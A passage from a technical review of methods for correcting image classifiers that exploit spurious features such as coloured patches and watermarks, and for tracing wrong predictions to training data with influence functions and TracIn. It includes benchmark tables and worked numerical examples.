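| Reactive, class | 40.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 99.4 | 6.1 |
| Reactive, artifact | 97.6 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 3.0 | 99.4 | 3.0 |
| Reactive, both | 97.6 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 99.4 | 6.1 |

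On ResNet18, correction with an artifact detector raised accuracy on pictures with a box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about one percentage point. No form of correction helped on the other two networks.

The clean accuracies of ResNet18 and VGG16 with P-ClArC suggest that each model predicts the same species for every clean image. The test set had 100 birds of each species, and the percentages fit a split in which 33 birds of species A had a box, leaving 67 clean birds of species A and 100 of species B. A model that always answers A would get 67 of these 167 right, or 40.1%, and one that always answers B would get 100 right, or 59.9%. These are exactly the clean accuracies of ResNet18 and VGG16, respectively, and the reported $F_1$ scores match as well.

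So the projection probably made ResNet18 predict A for every bird and VGG16 predict B for every bird. All the birds with a box belonged to species A, so ResNet18 could classify them correctly without recognising any. Adding the detector doesn't change this, because the images it selects go through the same projection. The 97.0% could come from a network that predicts A whenever the detector finds a box. Putting boxes beside birds of species B as well would show whether the corrected network can still distinguish the species.

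A second test used ten species and ten background objects, which appeared only with one of the species. To remove several artifacts at once, P-ClArC puts their vectors into the columns of a matrix $V$ and computes

$$h(a) = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z).$$

The inverse accounts for the overlap between vectors, so the method doesn't subtract a shared component twice. Every additional vector removes another dimension in which images can differ. In the two-activation example, removing two different directions would move every image to $z$ and make all predictions identical.

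A real layer has hundreds of dimensions, but far fewer directions separate the classes. In a network with ten classes, nine differences between logits are enough to determine the label. On EfficientNet-B0, one artifact vector had a cosine of 0.90 with the average direction of a bird species. Removing all ten artifacts from every image lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6% on ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% on VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% on EfficientNet-B0.

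Requiring both conditions kept accuracy on clean pictures at 93.3%, 91.8% and 83.4%, but EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on pictures with artifacts fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. The uncorrected 97.0% is inflated because the network could identify the species from the artifacts, but the correction is still of no use, since it leaves the network wrong on almost all of these pictures.

An operator with a good artifact detector could instead withhold these predictions and send the pictures to a dermatologist. This avoids the damage from the projection, but the number of referrals depends on how common the artifact is. If 2% of pictures have a reflection, referring them all is easy. Coloured patches appear in nearly half of the benign ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues retrieved, so referring every picture with a patch would defeat the purpose of the classifier. Bareeva and colleagues did not compare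 correction with referral. A correction is worth using only if a clinic can tolerate the number of mistakes it makes on the images it changes.

### Other ways to edit activations

Several methods try to do less damage than P-ClArC without retraining. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe three of them:

- SpuFix finds spurious directions with a principal component analysis and sets a direction's contribution to a class to zero when it is positive. Negative contributions stay as they are.
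- Iterative nullspace projection removes one direction after another until a linear classifier can no longer recover the concept.
- LEACE uses a closed formula that erases the concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

Removing a spurious feature at prediction time can still harm predictions for clean images, because making an artifact impossible to recover may require removing valid features that correlate with it. SpuFix is closer to Reactive ClArC, since it leaves the prediction unchanged when the spurious direction doesn't support the class.

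*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the vectors for different concepts more nearly orthogonal. In a test with timestamps added to every image, P-ClArC resisted the artifact better and damaged clean predictions less with these vectors than with ordinary ones. The method addresses the cause of the damage in the two-activation example, but only for concepts that someone has included among the vectors.

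More recent work edits CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks the last four layers of a CLIP model into 4,096 components and describes each in words, without using any images. A language model rates how strongly each description relates to background or location on a scale from 1 to 5, and the method switches off every component rated 3 or higher. The method doesn't require collecting images with and without the artifact, but the edit applies to all images, including those where the background is useful evidence.

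*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026) compares the internal concepts that a CLIP model uses for training images with water and with land backgrounds, and automatically selects the spurious ones to remove. It reports the best accuracy among the methods it compared on water birds in front of land, the hardest group. A control that removed the same number of strongly active concepts at random helps to show whether the choice of concepts matters. A similar control, such as a rule that answers A whenever the detector finds a box, would have improved Bareeva and colleagues' bird test.

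Removing more of the network doesn't guarantee a better correction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer of a skin-lesion model because they responded to artifacts such as plasters, rulers and red skin. Even with those neurons off, adding red colour to images of non-melanoma lesions lowered accuracy by more than 20%. Only retraining made the model much less sensitive to the artifacts.

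## Correcting by pruning, masking or retraining

Projection can be used only if someone has already identified the spurious feature and has sample images that contain it. An operator who buys a skin-lesion classifier from another company may not know the feature or have such images. If her own images contain no coloured patches, every attribution map she checks may highlight the lesion, and she will approve a model that fails on patients with patches.

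### Pruning what the approved images don't use

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a correction for this case. Their method, PCA-EGEM, starts from a small set of images whose predictions and attribution maps the operator has approved. It then weakens everything in the network that these images don't use. At each chosen layer, it works as follows:

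1. Run the approved images through the network and find the principal components of the layer's activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most.
2. For a new image, measure how far its activations lie from the approved images' mean along each component $k$. Call this distance $h_k$.
3. Multiply each distance by $c_k = \dfrac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2] + \lambda}$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the approved images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning.
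4. Convert the shortened distances back into activations and pass them to the next layer.

The two-activation layer from the section on projection shows how the method can correct a prediction without anyone knowing that patches exist. Its activations average (1, 1) on clean images, and the logit for "benign" is $a_1 + 2a_2 - 4$. Suppose the approved images have a variance of 4 in the first activation, which describes the lesion, and only 0.04 in the second, which responds to patches. With $\lambda = 0.36$, the factors are 0.92 and 0.1. A malignant lesion beside a patch, with activations (0, 5), moves to (0.08, 1.4), and its logit falls from 6 to −1.1. A clean benign lesion at (3, 1) keeps a positive logit of 0.8.

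These factors contain no attribution scores, although the method starts from them. Linhardt and colleagues write the relevance that flows from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ as $a_i w_{ij} d_j$, where $d_j$ sums up how the later layers respond. They ask for new weights that keep these relevances close to the old ones on the approved images while making $w_{ij} d_j$ as small as possible. The solution multiplies each old weight by the factor

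$$s_{ij} = \left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2 d_j^2]}\right)^{-1}.$$

If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, $\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$ cancels and only the activations remain. Attribution maps then matter only for choosing the approved images. In the main experiments, the approved images were simply correctly classified ones without the artifact, so the results are better evidence about pruning by activation than about attribution.

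The operator can't tune $\lambda$ on an artifact she has never seen. Linhardt and colleagues therefore choose the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation images by no more than a fixed amount. They used 5% and recommend 1% to 5%.

The test of PCA-EGEM added an artifact to every test image of every class. On ISIC2019, with 700 approved images per class, PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on images with a coloured patch by more than 10 percentage points, more than any alternative, and kept its accuracy on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images improved clean accuracy but barely changed accuracy on images with patches. This makes sense, because training on images without patches does not penalize the network for relying on them. PCA-EGEM did not remove the reliance completely either, and no method helped on grey-framed photographs of mountain bikes.

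PCA-EGEM can also remove valid evidence that is rare in the approved images. Linhardt and colleagues looked for such losses in a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They approved 200 images per class in which the LRP relevance fell mainly on the hair. In the original network, shirt collars lowered the score for blond hair, and pruning reduced this effect. The pruned network found more of the blond people among men and among people with neckties or goatees, but fewer among people wearing hats and in blurry pictures. Hair is hard to see in those pictures, so the original network had relied on weaker clues, which pruning removed. A clinic could see a similar loss on poorly lit photographs or on parts of the body that its approved images rarely show.

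Because of these losses, Linhardt and colleagues suggest monitoring disagreement between the original and the pruned model after deployment. In the two-activation example, the original model classifies the malignant lesion as benign and the pruned model classifies it as malignant, so the clinic could send the picture to a dermatologist. This check would require running both models on each image, but no attribution map. Linhardt and colleagues did not measure whether it would catch more errors than softmax confidence.

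### Subtracting the evidence from one subspace

If the operator does have training images with the artifact, she can look for it among the reasons behind the model's predictions without labelling any images. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, split a layer's activations into several groups of directions, called subspaces, and compute how much each one contributes to the logit. If the columns of the matrix $U_k$ span subspace $k$, its relevance is

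$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c),$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $c$ holds each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. The relevances of all subspaces add up to the relevance of the whole layer. The method, DRSA, searches for subspaces that are each very relevant to some images, and it balances the total relevance among them. A principal component analysis would look for directions in which activations vary, whether or not the model uses them.

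DRSA found four subspaces for the "carton" class of a VGG16 network, and the heatmaps for one of them highlighted the grey Chinese watermark. The relevance of this subspace distinguished images whose prediction relied on the watermark from other images with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters.

To correct a prediction, Chormai and colleagues subtract the watermark subspace's relevance from the "carton" logit, but only the part above its average for training images of cartons:

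$$f_{\text{corrected}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\; R_k(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_k]\big).$$

They subtract only the excess over the average because the subspace also carries some evidence unrelated to the watermark. But the average depends on how common the artifact is. In the two-activation layer, the second activation contributes 2 to the logit for a clean image and 10 for the image of a malignant lesion beside a patch. If the benign training images have no patches, the average is 2, so the correction subtracts 8 and the logit falls from 6 to −2. If half of them have a patch that contributes 10, the average is 6, so the correction subtracts only 4. The logit is then 2, and the lesion keeps its wrong label. The carton class is close to this second case, since Linhardt and colleagues found a watermark or web address in about 44% of its training images.

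Chormai and colleagues tested the correction on cartons and four classes that the network confuses with them, such as crates and envelopes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the images from the other four classes lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Leaving out the excess evidence from the watermark subspace raised it by 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks gained 4.8 points, but required making those images first. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so if the test used each image once, the gains correspond to nine and twelve more images classified correctly.

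### Hiding regions and weighting networks

Both of these corrections change activations or logits, but an operator could also hide part of the picture and run the model again. In the two-feature model, hiding the region with the highest attribution would remove the marker and change the label to malignant, which is the right correction if the lesion is malignant. But if the two weights were swapped, the same rule would hide the lesion, and the model would label the picture malignant because its only valid evidence was gone. Keeping only the highest-scoring region would fail with the original weights, because it would preserve the marker and discard the lesion.

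The operator needs to know which regions may count as evidence. For example, a segmenter could outline the lesion, and the software could hide any high-attribution region outside the outline. The fill matters too, because a black or grey rectangle may be out-of-distribution. Even a plausible fill can reveal that the model relies on little besides the hidden region. When Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the coloured patches, their classifier recognised far fewer benign lesions, because hiding the patches removed the shortcut without teaching the classifier to use the lesion itself.

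With several networks, the operator could give more weight to those that use the right part of the image:

$$p = \frac{\sum_m q_m\, p_m}{\sum_m q_m},$$

where $p_m$ is network $m$'s probability for "benign" and $q_m$ is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the lesion. Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, and the shares are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The plain average is 0.53, but the weighted average is 0.41, so the label changes to malignant. The weights help only when the networks differ. If all three learned the same shortcut from the same training images, they would all have similarly low shares, and the weighted average would be close to the plain one. A test of this method should use the plain average as its baseline, because averaging networks often improves accuracy by itself.

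### Penalising the wrong evidence during training

Retraining can teach the network to use other evidence. In 2017 Ross and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the training loss for large attributions in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. A simple penalty of this kind has the form

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{forbidden}} R_i^2,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss. Someone has to mark the forbidden region in every image that contributes to the penalty, and features such as blur or a colour tint have no region to mark. The penalty can also miss a shortcut if the attribution method does. In the saturated model, where either the lesion or the marker is enough, gradient times input gives the marker a score of zero. The penalty would then be zero as well, although the marker alone can still produce the label.

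RR-ClArC, which a different group introduced in 2024, penalises the network's response to a concept activation vector $v$ instead of a region. Delzer and Bender give its loss as

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \big(\nabla_a [m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v\big)^2.$$

The gradient measures how the logits $f(a)$ respond to a small change in the activations, and its product with $v$ measures how they respond to more of the artifact. The vector $m$ has one entry per class, and an entry of zero exempts that class. This could let a network ignore stripes when it recognises horses but still use them for zebras, which a projection applied to all classes can't do.

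A wrong vector causes errors here too. With the logit $a_1 + 2a_2 - 4$ and the correct patch vector (0, 1), the response is 2 and the squared penalty is 4, so training lowers the weight of the second activation towards zero. With the wrong vector (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) also give a penalty of zero. In a network with these weights, a patch would count as evidence that the lesion is malignant.

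### Changing the training images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), from 2023, gets its corrections from a person's judgements about altered images. For a skin-lesion classifier, it would work like this:

1. A generative model changes each training image slightly and realistically until the classifier changes its label. For a malignant lesion, it might add a coloured patch, which makes the classifier answer "benign".
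2. A dermatologist, called the teacher, looks at the altered image and decides whether the true label has changed.
3. If the lesion still looks malignant, the altered image joins the training set with the label "malignant". If the lesion itself now looks benign, CFKD discards the image.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the procedure can start again.

The new images are mostly of the kind the training set lacks, here malignant lesions beside patches, so CFKD can help even if the original set contains no such images. It also doesn't need labels for which images have patches. It doesn't use attribution scores, because the altered image shows what the classifier responds to.

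Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, remove the spurious feature from the training images instead. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a sum of small patterns from a dictionary. For handwritten digits, the dictionary consists of short pieces of pen strokes that an algorithm has learned from the training images. To describe an image $x$, the method finds coefficients $\alpha_j$ for the patterns $d_j$ that minimise

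$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|.$$

The second term sets most coefficients to zero, so each image uses few patterns. A remainder holds whatever the patterns don't reproduce, so the weighted patterns and the remainder add up to exactly the original image. An attribution method such as LRP can then score patterns instead of pixels.

Schnake and colleagues added a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every training image of the digit six. They ranked patterns by how strongly their attribution maps overlapped with the mark, subtracted the highest-ranked patterns from the training images, and trained new networks on the result. They tested these networks on digits where the marks appeared equally often in every class. The new networks scored within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks trained on images without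 marks. Removing pixels by their LRP scores instead left sharp edges and grey areas, and networks retrained on those images still relied somewhat on the mark.

The experiment made the task easier for DictXAI. The ranking replaced a person's judgement with a mask that showed exactly where the mark was. An operator with such a mask could inpaint the region directly, but the comparison didn't include that baseline. The reported gaps also seem to be based on the number of removed patterns that worked best on the test set, which an operator couldn't know in advance. Still, cleaning the data has one clear advantage over editing a network, because any model later trained on the cleaned images would also benefit.

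### Comparing the methods on scarce data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender (April 2026), compares several of these corrections on the same networks. It covers three methods that the study describes as based on explanations (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) and two that are not:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many images from each group.
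- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it has the highest loss.

A group here is a combination of class and spurious feature, such as malignant lesions with a patch. All the methods except CFKD require group labels for at least some of the images.

The study uses five datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | What the network should use | Spurious feature |
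|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background |
| Smiling (CelebA) | smile | opacity of a watermark |
| Blond (CelebA) | hair colour | gender |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | signs of cancer | colour tint of the hospital's images |
| Follicles (microscope images) | layers of cells | size of the follicle |

The first four datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other have the spurious feature. In the asymmetric version, the shares are 50% and 2%. Each version has 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each minority group. Follicles keeps its natural bias and all 1,507 images.

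The uncorrected networks, all ResNet-18s, scored well on validation images because these had the same bias as the training images. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network reached 99% accuracy in validation but only 9.2% on the worst group of the test set. The next table therefore gives the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by that on the worst group, both in percent. The corrections used the true group labels.

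| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
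| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
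| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD has the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its mean over all nine is 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for Group DRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% without correction. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where accuracy on the worst group dropped from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because only an expert can judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic.

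P-ClArC improved the average on every set, although it seriously damaged clean predictions in the earlier skin-lesion tests. One likely reason for the difference is that Delzer and Bender retrained the layers that follow the projection, so those layers could adapt to the missing direction. Their task also had only two classes.

CFKD's lead is probably smaller in practice. Its teacher was a second network trained on a version of the data without the bias. The other methods had no access to that information, and an operator with such data could train her classifier on it directly. A human teacher would have to judge 4,000 images, four altered versions of each of 1,000 originals. Bender is also the first author of the original CFKD paper, so the study is not a fully independent test of the method.

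DFR was tested at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the data equal for all methods. Outside Follicles, that left 32 images, which most of the networks already classified perfectly, so there was little left to learn from them. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR came second at 82.7%, behind CFKD's 83.9%, but the test set has only about 150 images, so the difference means little. A clinic with a hundred or so images from each group could reasonably try DFR first, since it is the simplest and fastest of the five methods.

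### Working without group labels

In practice, there may be no record of which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine sets, and automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw the clusters by hand. On Blond, SpRAy often grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into one of the minority groups, and only 20% of them had the right label.

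| Dataset, with SpRAy labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD (no labels needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
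| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

On these five sets, the mean accuracy of RR-ClArC fell from 79.1% with true labels to 75.8% with SpRAy labels, and that of P-ClArC from 77.6% to 74.3%. RR-ClArC made the Follicles network worse than it was without correction. But on symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC gained 7 points from SpRAy labels that were almost identical to the true ones. The labels can't explain that improvement, so differences of several points in these tables may be due to chance.

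### Why two validation images are too few

Much of this chance comes from tuning. Each method has settings, such as the layer to change or the strength of a penalty, and Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. For CFKD, which has no group labels, they instead used the share of altered images on which the teacher agreed with the network. A minority group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. One image therefore changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, while one image from a majority group of 98 changes it by about a quarter of a point.

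Each symmetric set has four minority validation images, so a corrected network that does no better than guessing on minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. P-ClArC's search covered 13 layers, two classes and two kinds of vector, which makes 52 combinations even before counting other settings. If all 52 networks guessed independently on these images, about three would get all four right. A network that is right on 90% of minority images would still miss at least one of the four about a third of the time. The search can therefore easily select a lucky network over a good one, and the risk grows with the number of settings. This may be why Group DRO, which had few settings to tune, gave more consistent results than RR-ClArC.

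The results fit this explanation. On asymmetric Blond, a projection after the first layer worked best in validation, but one after the sixth worked best on the test images. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the RR-ClArC network that came first in validation reached only 57.0%, while the one that came twelfth would have done about as well as the network tuned with true labels.

More minority images would help with every method. For a network that is right half the time, the standard error of a group's accuracy is 35 percentage points with two images and 7 points with 50. A clinic could collect 50 photographs of malignant lesions beside coloured patches. It could also paste patches into existing photographs, as long as it checks that the network reacts to pasted patches as it does to real ones.

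## Tracing a wrong prediction to training data

The corrections above use images the operator already has, such as samples with the artifact or a set she has approved. Sometimes she has only one wrong prediction, such as a melanoma classified as benign. She can then use training-data attribution to look for the training images whose removal or relabelling before training would have changed that prediction.

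The training images that most affected the prediction are not necessarily the ones that look most like the melanoma. A close match may have had no effect, because the network would have learned the same thing from thousands of other images. An image that looks nothing like the melanoma may still have mattered. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise one particular fish showed dogs.

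Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compared nearest neighbours with attribution scores by retraining. They trained a CLIP model on captioned photographs and chose 100 new photographs with their captions. For each new pair, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch. Removing the pair's nearest neighbours lowered the similarity between photograph and caption by 0.11, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all pairs. Removing the 400 examples with the highest TRAK scores lowered it by 0.36. The nearest training images are therefore a poor guide to what caused a prediction, even though they helped people judge some predictions in earlier experiments.

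### The influence function

Removing each training image in turn and retraining would answer the question for single images, but 20,000 images would require 20,000 training runs. Koh and Liang took a shortcut from statistics, the influence function, which estimates the result from the trained model alone. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on a labelled image $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ images. The derivation has four steps:

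1. Give one training image $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$.
2. At the new minimum, the gradient is zero: $\nabla R(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta) = 0$.
3. The parameters have moved only a short distance $\Delta$ from $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla R$ was zero. So $\nabla R$ is now about $H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
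4. Every image has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting $\Delta$ by the gradient of the test image's loss gives the change in that loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Relabelling an image is equivalent to removing it with its old label and adding it back with the new one. The estimate for relabelling therefore replaces the last gradient with the gradient for the old label minus the gradient for the new one.

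A model that predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input shows how good the approximation is. If its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the average of the training values, and $H$ is 1. For the values 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 6 changes $\theta$ by (4 − 6)/5, or −0.4. The actual change is −0.5, because the average of the remaining values is 3.5. With 5,000 values the error would be negligible.

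In the formula, the gradient for the test image shows which parameter changes would affect this prediction. The gradient for the training image shows how strongly that image's loss depends on the parameters. It is largest for images that the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled images tend to have the most influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training images. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the losses on those images, removing one image will hardly move the parameters that way.

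Koh and Liang used a linear classifier for handwritten ones and sevens to check whether the Hessian is needed. When they left it out, every training seven appeared to help the model recognise a test seven, but including it showed that many were harmful because, by the model's measure, they were very different from the test image.

The Hessian also makes the method computationally demanding. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang instead compute products of the Hessian with vectors, without forming the matrix itself. Each product takes about as long as computing a gradient, and they use many of them to solve $H s = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ for $s$. At each step, they use either all the training images or a single image sampled at random, which is faster but noisier. They then need only one gradient and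 one dot product for each training image. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, $H$ may not have a usable inverse, so they apply damping, which means adding a small constant to its diagonal.

### TracIn

TracIn, by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. When a training step uses image $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, it changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$. The loss on the test image then falls by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$. Adding up these amounts over all the steps that used $z$ gives its share of the total fall in loss. Few people store every step, so in practice the sum runs over $k$ saved checkpoints:

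$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i).$$

Suppose a network with two parameters misclassifies a melanoma as benign. The operator computes the melanoma's loss for the wrong label, "benign", so training images that lowered this loss pushed the network towards the error. At one checkpoint with a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient of this loss is (1, −2). A training image with gradient (2, −1) scores 0.1 × (1 × 2 + (−2) × (−1)), or 0.4, so it pushed the network towards the error. An image with gradient (−1, 1) scores 0.1 × (−1 − 2), or −0.3, so it pushed the network away from the error.

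The next table adds a third image and compares TracIn with the influence function. We assume that the average loss curves four times as strongly along the first parameter as along the second, so that $H$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last column leaves out the factor $1/n$.

| Training image | Gradient | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 2.5 |
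| B | (−1, 1) | −0.3 | −2.25 |
| C | (3, 1) | 0.1 | −1.25 |

TracIn and the influence function give image C different scores. Training on C moves the first parameter towards the error and the second away from it. TracIn includes both effects in full, but the influence function includes only a quarter of the first, because the other training images limit how far that parameter can move.

The operator has to note which label she used, because switching labels would flip all the signs in the table. In a two-class model that gives "benign" a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the loss for the true label, "malignant", is nine times as large as the gradient for "benign" and points in the opposite direction. Garima and colleagues call images with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents, since a word like "helpful" is confusing when the label itself is wrong.

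They also show a photograph of a microphone that a ResNet-50 classified as a band-aid. The strongest proponents showed microphones of a different style, so they suggest that adding training images like the misclassified one might fix the error. They did not retrain the network to test this.

TracIn needs one gradient for each training image at each checkpoint, and the choice of checkpoints matters. Checkpoints saved after training has converged add little because their gradients are tiny. In one network, an early checkpoint revealed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one revealed more of the mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists the use of selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

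### Do the estimates hold for deep networks?

The influence function's derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Linear classifiers satisfy this assumption, and Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also tested a convolutional network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

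Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on a range of networks. They started with networks trained on measurements of iris flowers, which were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and true influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening another network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. These estimates used the exact Hessian, so the approximations needed for large networks can't explain the errors. Basu and colleagues attribute them to the straight-line approximation in the third step of the derivation, which gets worse as the loss curves more sharply.

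The accuracy of the influence estimates also depended on the test image, which is a problem for an operator who wants to trace a single mistake. On ImageNet, even the "true" influence, measured by retraining without the image, was unreliable, because leaving out one image in more than a million changes the model so little that random variation between training runs can hide the effect.

Bae and colleagues replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that influence functions in deep networks answer a different question from leave-one-out retraining. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, they approximate what happens when the trained network, with parameters $\theta^s$, adjusts to a change in the weight of one image while staying close to its present state:

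$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n \sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

Here, $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on training image $i$ has moved from its current output, and the last term keeps the parameters from moving far. With a negative $\epsilon$, the network forgets image $z$ while everything else changes as little as possible. This question does not require training to have reached a minimum. The calculation replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues and is therefore invertible once damping is added. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on language models, still justifies its influence calculation this way.

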